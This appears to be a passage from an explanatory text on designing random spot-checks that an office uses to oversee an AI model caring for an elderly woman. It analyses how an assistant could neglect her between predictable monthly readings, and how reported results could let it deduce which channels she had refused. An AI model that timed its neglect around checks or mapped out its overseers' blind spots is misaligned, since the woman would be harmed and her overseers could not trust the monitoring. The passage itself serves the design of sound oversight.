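A remark about a past reading could be more useful to it. If the office took exactly one reading a month and she mentioned on the 4th that a nice man had rung to ask how she was, the assistant could neglect her until the next month without affecting the score. Drawing afresh every day prevents this, since a call on the 4th does not make another on the 5th any less likely. The disadvantage is that the readings come irregularly. In a 30-day month, the chance of having none at all is

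(29/30)³⁰ = 36%

The monthly explanations would also gradually reveal her refusals. The office would take about 12 readings a year, and the chance that a particular approved channel never came up in that time is (3/4)¹², or about 3%. After a year, an assistant that heard about every reading could be fairly sure which channels she had refused. The office could explain the results by letter, or wait until the company was about to clear the assistant's memory. But waiting would let mistaken readings stand longer before she could correct them.
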